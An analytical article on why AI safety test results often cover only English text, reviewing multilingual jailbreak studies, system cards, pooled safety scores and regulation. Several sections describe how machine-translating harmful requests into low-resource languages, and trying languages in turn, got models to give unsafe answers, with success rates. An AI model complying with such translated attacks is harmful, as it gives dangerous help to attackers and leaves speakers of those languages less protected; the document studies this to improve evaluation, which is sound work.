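# Languages and input types as unstated limits of AI safety evidence

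## What a safety result covers

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text how to continue and answer text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime, and test those refusals before release. Safety evidence consists of test results and other findings offered to support a claim that a system is acceptably safe. Most of this evidence comes from requests typed in English, although people use the same models in hundreds of languages, and often by voice or with a picture attached. The scope of a piece of safety evidence is the set of languages, input types and conditions to which it applies. Developers and researchers often don't state the scope.

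### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes the usual two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of internet text. If the collection contains Swahili, the model learns some Swahili without being taught it as a separate subject, because predicting the next word of a Swahili sentence takes some knowledge of the language.

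Refusing comes from the second stage, post-training, which uses far fewer examples than the first. Human labellers write example answers and rank the model's outputs from best to worst. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward in further training. OpenAI told its labellers to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. It also had a copy of GPT-4 use a written rubric to sort answers into classes such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content and a safe answer. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be harmless. OpenAI included the second reward because an early version had also refused innocent questions, a fault called over-refusal.

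Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of data than safety training does, so a model ends up with abilities that its safety training didn't cover. *Jailbroken* (2023) called this "mismatched generalization". Its experiments mostly used encoded text, and the paper drew on them to warn about how far safety training can be expected to carry across languages. The mismatch explains why a model could be less safe in some languages, but it doesn't show how large the gap is or that every language has one. Refusals learned in English may well carry over to French, for example. The same problem arises with images. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that what safety training covers depends on the type of input, so a model that gains the ability to read images needs safety training that takes images into account.

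### From a test to a claim

A safety test needs a set of requests, a model to answer them and a way to judge the answers. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 144 open datasets, ranging in size from 40 handwritten prompts to 21.5 million multiple-choice questions that a program built from survey responses. Some datasets contain plain requests, and others contain jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Testers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer.

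People take a long time to read thousands of answers, so testers often use an automated grader, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is safe. The grader also judges answers better in some languages than in others. The ten-language exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) therefore had human annotators check the grader's verdicts and counted the disagreements.

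*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test of a single open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The model answered 75 English prompts, and an automated grader marked none of the answers unsafe. When the same prompts were machine-translated into five other languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Tagalog, the grader marked 35 of 375 answers unsafe, an attack success rate of 9.3%, with five to eight unsafe answers in each language.

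Suppose the testers had stopped after English and announced that the model refuses harmful requests. Their reasoning would have run like this:

1. The model gave no unsafe answer to these typed English requests.
2. Neither the language nor the input type of a request affects whether the model answers it safely.
3. So the model refuses harmful requests.

Generalizing from 75 requests to all requests of the same sort is a standard statistical problem. Zero failures in *n* independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, which here is 4%. Testing a thousand more English prompts without a failure would lower that limit, but it would not support premise 2, because English trials provide no information about whether the model behaves the same way in Swahili.

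In this test, premise 2 looks false, at least for the translator, model and grader taken together. If the language of a prompt made no difference, the probability that none of the 35 unsafe answers would be to English prompts is below two in a thousand. The translation program may have garbled some prompts, the grader may have misread answers in languages it handles badly, the model may have been trained on too little text in those languages, or a prompt may have meant something else in another culture. The test cannot separate these causes. If grading errors explain the whole difference, the model could be as safe in Swahili as in English, but the English score alone would not show whether it is.

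Not every model has a safety gap between English and other languages. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned a perfect safety score on 670 English prompts and on the full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 0.65 to 0.53. The claim that a safety result carries over to other languages therefore needs evidence for the particular model and languages involved.

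A safety case is the place to write down such a premise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides safety cases into claims, arguments and evidence. In the example, statement 3 is the claim, statement 1 is the evidence, and statement 2 is the part of the argument that people tend to skip. The paper also notes that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on well-specified system boundaries, which general-purpose AI models lack.

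### The operational design domain

Developers of automated driving systems draw such a boundary by specifying where and when a car is meant to drive itself, because no amount of testing shows that it can do so safely everywhere. SAE J3016, the field's standard vocabulary, calls this specification the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, reproduces the definition as the operating conditions in which "a given driving automation system or feature thereof is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ASAM, a standards organisation for automotive testing, gives the example of a motorway chauffeur system whose domain is a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only.

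Once a domain is defined, the safety claim applies to that domain. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) describe the developer's task as justifying that a function is free from unreasonable risk in its intended context, which the domain specifies. According to Hawkins in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, the developer must then show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. The domain also determines which tests to run and what the datasets have to cover, so omissions are dangerous. If nobody lists low, glaring sunlight as a condition, it may never be tested, and developers may not learn that the cameras fail in it until the vehicle is carrying passengers.

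*Road Vehicles*, an international standard for specifying the conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to operate, allows unlimited conditions only at level 5, the highest level of automation. A developer who calls a language model safe without qualification is in effect making a similarly unlimited claim, covering every language and type of input.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the idea to AI systems in general. She argues that a general model with no defined domain has so many applications and risks that nobody can evaluate its safety. Her taxonomy of conditions covers the field of application, the people involved, their protected characteristics, the interfaces and data through which harm can arise, and the assets at stake. It lists language as a protected characteristic, alongside age and religion.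 This classification fits people who are harmed because protection is weak in their language, but it fits less well when language is a property of the input, which any user can change from one message to the next.

### What corresponds to road and weather

For a language model, the language of the request is the closest equivalent to the type of road. A developer can list the languages tested, much as a carmaker lists motorways and leaves out city streets. Languages differ mainly in how much text exists to train on. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for training, however many people speak it. Several studies classify a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Swahili falls below that threshold despite being one of the most widely spoken languages in Africa. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific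 Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, nonetheless class it as mid-resource, because it has more curated datasets than a language like Hausa. A result for "low-resource languages" can therefore include Swahili in one paper and exclude it in another.

A safety result may depend on the form in which a language is used, as well as on the language itself. Many people code-switch, using two or more languages within one message or conversation. Many also transliterate, writing a language in a script other than its usual one. Arabic speakers online, for instance, commonly write Arabic in Latin letters, a practice called Arabizi. A test in standard written Arabic covers favorable conditions and does not show how a model handles Arabizi or Arabic mixed with another language.

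Safety results are also limited by modality, the type of input or output, such as text, image or speech. A spoken request may use the same words as a typed one but reach the model through a type of input that the safety tests didn't cover. Few safety tests go beyond text. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the vast majority of more than 200 known safety evaluations cover text-based systems.

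### Two people at risk

The comparison with driving leaves out users who deliberately look for a model's weak spots. Research on languages therefore distinguishes unintentional from intentional risk, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026).

When a model's protections are weaker in a language, the first people at risk are ordinary speakers who want nothing forbidden. The review cites a study in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe for humans. It also notes that code-switching, or mixing languages, is normal in African settings, so a model that is less safe with mixed languages is less safe with everyday speech there.

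The second danger is that attackers can choose which language to use. They do not need to speak it, as researchers showed in 2023 by giving GPT-4 machine-translated requests. The people harmed may live anywhere, including places where everyone uses the model in English.

The relevant rate of unsafe answers depends on who is using the model. In the test with 75 prompts, the rate for a Tagalog speaker was 6.7%. An attacker would pick Swahili or Bengali, where the rate was 10.7%, or would try every request in all five languages and need only one of them to work. Trying all five would have drawn an unsafe answer to between 8 and 35 of the 75 requests, depending on how often the same request failed in more than one language. The pooled rate of 9.3% is therefore too high for the Tagalog speaker and too low for the attacker.

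An average across languages can hide a very low score in one of them. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, recalculated published harmlessness scores for several older models. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, scored 94.0 in English and averaged 69.3 over ten languages, but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

### Why the limit goes unstated

Much of this narrow coverage comes from reusing existing datasets. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues catalogued, 113 (78.5%) are in English only, and the catalogue leaves out image and audio datasets by design. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their material from older ones. A tester who uses a standard set of prompts therefore adopts someone else's choice of language, perhaps made years earlier, and may never think of it as a choice. Testers' own backgrounds can also narrow the scope.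 OpenAI acknowledged that the outside experts who tested GPT-4 typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries.

A long list of languages can also obscure the limit. Onuoha and colleagues describe how a dataset advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain, for one language, a few hundred machine-translated prompts that a single annotator checked. A reader who sees that a developer evaluated a model in many languages will reasonably assume that the tests in each language were about as rigorous as those in English.

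A developer can state the limits of its safety evidence briefly. OpenAI did so in the GPT-4 System Card, its public account of the model's risks and safeguards. A footnote says that OpenAI designed and tested its safety measures mainly in English and from a US-centric point of view. It adds that there was some evidence of the measures carrying over to other languages, but no robust testing. The document also explicitly excludes image input from its scope.

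Yong and colleagues examined how often researchers do this. They searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology, and found nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They read these papers, discarded the 28% that were unrelated to the safety of language models, and recorded which languages each of the others studied. When a paper named no language, they inferred it from the datasets.

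| Year | English only | Other languages, alone or with English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 6 | 1 |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 |

The gap described in the paper widened in absolute terms, from 5 papers to 83, but the share of English-only papers hardly changed, from 76% in 2023 to 77% in 2024. Research on other languages therefore grew about as fast as research on English, from a far smaller base. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Smaller languages mostly appeared in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered some 30 languages.

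Every reviewed paper on a language other than English named the languages it studied, but 50.6% of the English-only papers never mentioned English. Bender's rule, a norm in linguistics named after Emily Bender, asks researchers to name the language they work on even when it is English. Two annotators agreed closely on which papers complied (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The papers came from conferences chosen as the most linguistically diverse available, so the results probably make the field look better than it is.

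The review also briefly examines developers' system reports. Among the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, 24 had one. Twenty of those models supported a wide range of languages, and five of the reports mentioned multilingual safety training and red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures.

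## Finding language and input coverage in developers' documentation

Developers report a model's safety tests at release in a document called a system card, or in Google's case a model card. Long ones run to more than 200 pages and cover dozens of tests, which may differ in scope. To know what the evidence covers, a reader has to check, for each result, which languages the testers used and whether the developer reports them separately, whether they tested the bare model or the finished product, and whether they gave it any input besides text.

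Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is useful for practice because Anthropic names the languages used in some tests but not in others. Both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted people and organisations.

### Languages named, and for which tests

Section 4.1 of the card describes single-turn tests, in which the model receives one message and gives one answer. The harmful requests span 16 policy areas in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Harmless requests in the same areas and languages measure over-refusal. Anthropic notes in later captions that its single-turn results on child safety, self-harm and disordered eating also include all tested languages. The language coverage for short requests is therefore clear. The tests leave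 out Bengali and Swahili, the languages with the most unsafe answers in the 75-prompt test described earlier, though that test used a different model.

Anthropic does not name the languages used in its multi-turn tests. In these, a Claude model plays a user, following a persona and tactics written by policy experts, and tries over several messages to steer the tested model towards harm. On suicide and self-harm, the bare model behaved appropriately throughout 60% of such conversations and responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single requests. The two figures come from different grading rules, so the gap between them means little, but the model clearly had more trouble with long conversations. Readers cannot tell whether any of those conversations were in Hindi, or which languages Anthropic used for its 600 election prompts or for the 122 cybersecurity requests it put to Claude Code, its coding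 agent.

The omission matters more in the tests of Fable's safeguards against hackers. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours on them and sent over 6,500 requests. A second company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts, and a third, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, meaning one that is easy to find and use, works on many tasks, and takes attackers well beyond what they could already do. It doesn't say which languages were used in any of the three exercises. Skilled testers may well have tried several, since switching languages is one of the easiest things an attacker can do. But unless someone documents this, the result cannot count as evidence about languages other than English.

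English-only testing is easier to defend when the purpose is to find out how much a model can do. A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon is meant to measure the model's best performance, and a model trained mostly on English will usually perform best in English, so the result should be close to the ceiling. English-only testing is harder to defend for refusals, because developers do most of their safety training in English and an English test therefore probably shows refusals at their most reliable. Alignment tests, which check for deception and other behaviour the developer did not intend, have no obvious best or worst language. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card has no separate heading for languages in its chapters on dangerous capabilities and alignment.

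Searching a card for the word "multilingual" can turn up tests that don't measure safety. In this card, the results are SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers programming languages, and scores on GMMLU and MILU, which measure a model's knowledge in various human languages. A language missing from one card may also be covered in another document. Anthropic refers readers to the earlier Claude Opus 5 card for much of its method, so it makes sense to check such references before concluding that a developer never stated a limit.

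### What a pooled score can hide

Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% for the bare model on the single-turn harmful requests. This is the share of prompts, across all seven languages, for which the answer did not facilitate the requested harm. Anthropic breaks the result down by subject and attributes Fable 5.1's lower score than Claude Opus 5 mainly to answers about illegal substances, and to a lesser extent to those about disordered eating and targeted violence. Section 4.1 does not break the result down by language.

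A pooled harmless rate can be compatible with a much lower rate in one language. If each of *k* languages supplied the same number of prompts, the pooled rate was *p*, and every failure occurred in one language, that language's rate would be 1 − *k*(1 − *p*). With seven languages and a pooled rate of 94.67%, this gives 1 − 7(0.0533), or about 63%. The pooled score could therefore reflect six languages at 100% and one at about 63%, or all seven at 94.67%. This is a calculation, not a finding about Claude, and nothing in the card suggests that any language scored 63%.

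The same calculation is more reassuring for other results in the card:

| Single-turn test | Pooled harmless rate | Lowest possible rate in one of seven equally weighted languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All policy areas, bare model | 94.67% | 62.7% |
| Disordered eating, bare model | 95.69% | 69.8% |
| Suicide and self-harm, bare model | 99.30% | 95.1% |
| All policy areas, claude.ai | 99.53% | 96.7% |
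| Child safety, bare model | 99.90% | 99.3% |

The pooled child safety score is so high that, if the prompts were spread evenly across languages, each language must have scored within 0.7 points of perfect. A separate table of scores by language would therefore add little. Such a breakdown is most useful when the pooled score is in the middle of the range.

Equal weighting is an assumption, because Anthropic does not say in section 4.1 how many prompts each language had. If one language supplied fewer than 5.33% of the prompts, the model could have failed every one of them and still scored 94.67% overall. Failures in smaller groups affect the overall score even less. Sixteen policy areas in seven languages make 112 combinations, each with about 0.9% of the prompts if they are divided equally. With that split, even the overall score of 99.53% on claude.ai is consistent with a harmless rate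 of 47% for one policy area in one language.

An average can hide changes between models in the same way. Fable 5.1's rate on the bare model is 1.67 points lower than Opus 5's. That could be a small drop in every language, or a drop of nearly 12 points in one language and none in the other six. The margin of error printed beside the score (±0.73 points) can't show which, because it describes how precisely Anthropic measured the average. Testing more prompts would shrink the margin without showing how much the rate varies between languages.

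Seven more numbers would settle the matter. A single extra number, the lowest score in any language, would settle most of it.

### The bare model and the product

The two columns in Anthropic's results come from different setups. The 94.67% is for the model accessed through the API, the interface developers use to build software on it, with no system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's first message). The 99.53% is for claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, with a near-final version of its system prompt. That prompt removed about nine-tenths of the harmful answers. On the equal-weight assumption, the lowest possible score for any one language rises from 63% to 97%, so the prompt must also have removed most of the harmful answers in any language that did badly without it.

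This improvement applies to people who use claude.ai. A company that builds a Hindi homework helper on the API writes its own system prompt or uses none, so the lower figure is a better guide to what its pupils will get. Anthropic encourages such companies to add safeguards to their system prompts, particularly for child safety and for users in distress.

Anthropic ran both sets of tests without the further safeguards it uses in production, such as probes that check conversations as they happen, so neither figure describes the whole product. These safeguards would normally make the product safer than the test results indicate, but they may also work better in some languages than in others. A program that screens messages may work well in English and poorly in Korean, and tests run without it would not reveal the difference.

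The test setup can differ between tables in the same system card. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran the main safety benchmarks without system-level safeguards to check the model's underlying behaviour, but ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. Combining scores from both tables in one safety case would mix evidence about two different systems.

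### Pictures and speech

Claude Fable 5.1 accepts images and answers in text. Its card's "Multimodal" section is in the chapter on capabilities. The chapter on harmful requests has no separate test with images, but it reports an observation from policy experts who reviewed conversations about disordered eating. When users shared pictures of their bodies, the model had become more willing to comment on their health based on their shape or size. A test using only typed requests could not have found this change. Anthropic calls it a minor regression and reports that the claude.ai system prompt mitigated it.

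The GPT-6 Astra system card has a separate section on images. OpenAI sent the model disallowed requests that combine text with an image and measured how often the response was safe. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its one decline, on hateful content, was not statistically significant. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a later model called GPT-6.1 Terra, also has a vision section.

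The text in a request that includes an image is still in some language, but OpenAI doesn't name the language in its account of the image test. A developer could therefore publish good results for images and for Hindi without ever testing an image with a question in Hindi. There are too many combinations of language and input type for any developer to test them all, but developers can at least state in the card which ones they tested.

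A reader can start with the list of inputs a model accepts and look for a safety result for each. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video as that model's inputs. Some of the evidence may be in another document. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists separate cards for its audio models, including Gemini 3.8 Audio, whose card is dated three weeks after that of Gemini 3.8 Flash. A shared version number is not enough reason to apply a result from one model's card to another model.

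### Three developers compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish different parts of the picture.

| Card | Languages in the safety tests | How it reports them | Separate image safety test | What the developer tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Seven named, for single-turn requests | One pooled rate | None in the chapter on harmful requests | Bare model, and claude.ai with its system prompt |
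| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | None named in the model safety chapter | No separate result | Yes, with a score | Mostly the model without system-level safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | "Multiple languages" | Change from the previous model | Yes, as a change from the previous model | Automated tests of safety policies |

OpenAI's main benchmarks use conversations representative of difficult examples from real use. ChatGPT's users write in many languages, so these benchmarks may cover more than Anthropic's seven. But OpenAI does not report the mix of languages, and benchmarks that reflect real use would contain few examples from languages with few users.

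Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports text safety, multilingual safety and safety with images on separate lines, but gives only the change from Gemini 3.0 Pro for each. The changes are +0.10, +0.11 and −0.33 percentage points, respectively. Lower scores are better on these tests, so the model became slightly safer with images and slightly less safe on the other two measures.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports text safety and multilingual safety on separate lines. Compared with Gemini 3.7 Flash, text safety improved by 0.4 points and multilingual safety got worse by 5.4, so a card with only the text line would have shown a small improvement. Google DeepMind describes the multilingual result as a slight regression, but whether 5.4 points is slight depends on the starting score, which the difference alone doesn't show. A rise in unsafe answers from 1% to 6.4% would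 be more than a sixfold increase, while a rise from 40% to 45.4% would be an increase of about an eighth.

To work out a model's current score from reported differences, a reader needs an older card with an actual score and every difference reported since, and has to assume that the tests stayed the same. This can mean tracing several cards, since Google DeepMind published or updated cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between May and September 2026. OpenAI warns against this kind of comparison for its own cards because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

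For the same reason, nobody can use the table to rank the three developers by safety. They asked different questions and graded the answers by different rules. Outside testers can avoid this problem by giving every model the same tests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) did this for seven models, using one protocol that covered text, images combined with text, and image generation, and included multilingual tests.

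The cards go out of date within months. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, eleven weeks after the one for GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon updated on 13 October. The results in the table apply only to the models named there, not to their successors.

### What the law asks for

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), as signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report must list, among other things, the languages and output modalities the model supports. Developers may include this information in a system card.

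A developer could satisfy this part of the Act by listing a hundred supported languages, even if it ran every safety test in English. The Act also doesn't require developers to list input modalities. The required entry for Claude Fable 5.1 would be "text", which wouldn't tell a reader that users can send the model pictures. In the card, Anthropic writes that Claude is multilingual, that the quality of its output varies by language and that it outputs only text.

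SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and give the results. The Act uses that term only for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The duty therefore doesn't cover most of what section 4.1 of Anthropic's card measures, such as advice on illegal drugs. Where the duty applies, developers need not state which languages they used in the assessments.

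Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code goes further than SB 53 on modalities. Its documentation form covers the types of input as well as output. For the most capable models, its safety and security chapter requires evaluations in the modalities relevant to the risk. A developer whose model could give dangerous help in response to a photograph would struggle to meet that requirement with text-only tests.

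The Code is vaguer about languages. The form mentions language as one feature that a developer can include in a general description of its training, testing and validation data. The safety chapter doesn't list languages to test, but it calls for evaluators to try as hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities as a realistic misuser would. Since any misuser can use a translation program, one could read this as a duty to test in more than English, though the Code doesn't make that explicit. Under the Code, developers should also give the EU's AI Office a few random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Those samples would often show the regulator which language a test used, but the public wouldn't see them.

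Neither set of rules, then, would oblige Anthropic to publish the seven figures behind its 94.67%.

### Whether to publish the weak languages

Developers have a serious reason not to publish such figures. A table with 99% for six languages and 63% for the seventh would show anyone planning misuse which language to try first. The developer may need weeks or months to correct the weakness, while the model remains in use.

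But an attacker can easily get this information without the developer's help. The 75-prompt test described earlier compared six languages using only machine translation and an automated grader, and an attacker with one particular request in mind needs far fewer attempts. Withholding the table delays such a person by an afternoon. It does more harm to a Hindi-language health service that is choosing between models, because the service has no other quick way to learn that one of them is less safe for its patients, and may not suspect a difference.

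Developers already publish other kinds of weaknesses. Anthropic reports that its model sometimes relaxes a limit it set earlier in a conversation, and that it is somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. This information is at least as useful to an attacker as knowing which language a model is weak in, and Anthropic evidently decided that readers should have it.

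Secrecy is easier to justify where a single success could be catastrophic, as with biological weapons. Naming the affected language before the developer has fixed the fault might then be too risky, even if it saved an attacker only a little effort. This justifies withholding the language's name for a time, but not the list of languages tested, the number of prompts in each or the lowest score. The developer can still give regulators and outside evaluators the full table. SB 53 already allows similar redactions in the reports it requires. A developer may remove details to protect public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the complete version for five years.

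## Comparing a model's safety across languages

A developer can score a model separately in each language with a simple test. The tester takes a set of harmful requests in English, has each one translated in full into a second language, sends both versions to the model, and grades every answer by the same rules. Each request then has one result per language.

Comparing a model's safety across languages requires using the same requests in each language. If a model gave unsafe answers to 5% of one set in English and 12% of a different set in Hindi, the Hindi set might have contained harder requests. Using translations of the same requests rules out that explanation, but errors in translation or grading could still affect the results. The comparison also can't show which part of a request caused the difference, because translating the whole request changes every part at once, as *Component Translation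 and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out.

### GPT-4 in twelve languages

In the best-known test of this kind, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set, into twelve languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They translated the answers back into English and sorted them by hand into three groups: answers that engaged with the request, refusals, and unclear answers, which were nonsensical or showed neither harm nor refusal. Their attack success rate is the share of requests that got an answer in the first group.

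| Languages | Attack success rate in each | Mean of the four | At least one of the four worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-resource: Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani | 53.1%, 43.1%, 28.9%, 16.0% | 35.2% | 79.0% |
| Mid-resource: Bengali, Thai, Hebrew, Ukrainian | 13.3%, 10.4%, 7.1%, 2.3% | 8.3% | 21.9% |
| High-resource: Hindi, Arabic, Mandarin, Italian | 6.5%, 3.7%, 2.7%, 0.6% | 3.4% | 11.0% |
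| English | 1.0% | | |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests for which at least one of the four low-resource translations worked. The paper says this models an attacker who tries one language after another. For a single request to GPT-4 in one of these languages, the chance of an unsafe answer was 53% in Zulu, the worst case, and 35% on average.

A combined rate like this can only rise as testers add languages, so it means little without the number of languages tried. It also indicates how much the failures overlapped between languages. If GPT-4 had failed on the same requests in every language, the combined rate would have been 53%, the same as for Zulu alone. If failures in the four languages had been independent, it would have been 1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840), or about 84%. The actual rate was 79%, near the figure for independent failures, so which requests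 got through varied a good deal between languages. A tester who saw GPT-4 refuse a particular request in Zulu would have learned little about whether it would refuse the same request in Gaelic.

Later papers tend to omit that the 79% figure counts success in any one of four languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports a rise from under 1% to 79%, and the review by Lemofouet and colleagues reports a 79% success rate on GPT-4. Neither mentions the condition. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the source of the 75-prompt test, notes that its own rates are far below 79%. But its pooled rate of 9.3% is an average over single languages, so the comparable figure is 35%.

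GPT-4 refused 45% of the Gaelic requests and under 5% of the Hmong ones, yet attacks in Hmong succeeded less often because two-thirds of the Hmong answers were unclear. Often GPT-4 only identified the language or translated the request into English. Hmong looks safer than Gaelic in the table mainly because GPT-4 was bad at Hmong. A successor with better Hmong would lose that protection unless it also learned to refuse these requests.

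### MultiJail

In the same month, Deng, Zhang and colleagues published a test with better translations in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). They began with a pilot, machine-translating 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report into 30 languages and sending them to ChatGPT. The average rate of unsafe responses was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. OpenAI had written those prompts to get past safeguards, which may be why even the lower figure is high.

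For the main test, Deng and colleagues added 300 requests from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset and had native speakers translate all 315 into nine languages. A second group of native speakers checked a sample of the translations. The result, MultiJail, was the first multilingual jailbreak dataset with human translations, and testers still use it. The researchers sent the requests to ChatGPT and GPT-4, translated the answers into English and had GPT-4 grade them.

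| Unsafe answers | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.9% | 10.2% |
| At least one of the three low-resource languages | 35.2% | 22.9% |

Deng and colleagues report a threefold risk of unsafe answers in low-resource languages compared with high-resource ones. The ratio to English alone is much larger, about 24 for ChatGPT, but it is based on only two unsafe English answers out of 315. One more would have cut the ratio to 16. When the English rate is near zero, a difference in percentage points is a more stable measure than a ratio.

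Both research teams tested the same version of GPT-4, so their results can be checked against each other. In English they found unsafe rates of 0.96% and 0.95%. In Bengali the rates were 13.3% and 12.7%, in Chinese 2.7% and 3.5%, and in Italian 0.6% and 2.5%. Those are close, given that one team used machine translation and human graders and the other did the reverse, with different requests. The distance between the two headline results, 79% and roughly 10%, therefore seems to come mostly from the choice of languages and from the counting rule. (Deng and colleagues have a 79% of their own, which is easy to confuse with the first. It is GPT-4's unsafe rate when an attacker adds a well-known English jailbreak to each request and may try every language.)

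Deng and colleagues also tried to close the gap. They wrote 50 English training examples, about a third of them harmful requests with safe answers, had ChatGPT translate them into the nine languages, and trained ChatGPT further on the resulting 500. Its average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. Since so little training removed more than half of the unsafe answers, a shortage of safety training in those languages was probably a large part of the problem. More safety examples made the model safer still but worse at ordinary tasks.

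### Two measures from the same answers

Some newer studies report the conditional bypass rate instead of comparing attack success rates in English and another language. The conditional bypass rate is the share of requests a model answers safely in English that it answers unsafely in the other language. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same model.

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests in English and in a second language and gets these results:

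| | Unsafe in the other language | Safe in the other language | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe in English | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Unsafe in English | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

The conditional bypass rate is 270 out of 900, or 30%. The attack success rate is 10% in English and 31% in the other language, a gap of 21 percentage points. The conditional rate leaves out the bottom row, where the responses to 60 requests changed from unsafe to safe after translation.

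In general, let *e* be the share of requests answered unsafely in English, *c* the conditional bypass rate and *r* the share of the unsafe English answers that become safe in the other language. Then

gap = (1 − *e*)*c* − *er*

which here is 0.9 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.21. When *e* is tiny, the last term nearly vanishes and the two measures almost agree. For GPT-4 in Zulu, with *e* below 1%, the gap was 52 points and the conditional rate must have been between 52% and 54%. The choice of measure starts to matter when a model fails often in English as well.

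The conditional bypass rate, the share of requests answered safely in English that are answered unsafely in a second language, can be positive even when language makes no difference to safety. For example, a model might give an unsafe answer 10% of the time, at random, in every language. Of 1,000 requests, it answers 900 safely in English, and it answers 90 of those unsafely in the second language, so the conditional rate is 10%. But it also answers safely 90 of the 100 requests that it answered unsafely in English, so the overall unsafe rate is still 10% and the gap between the languages is zero. Even a model that is safer in the second language has a positive conditional rate if any request goes from safe to unsafe.

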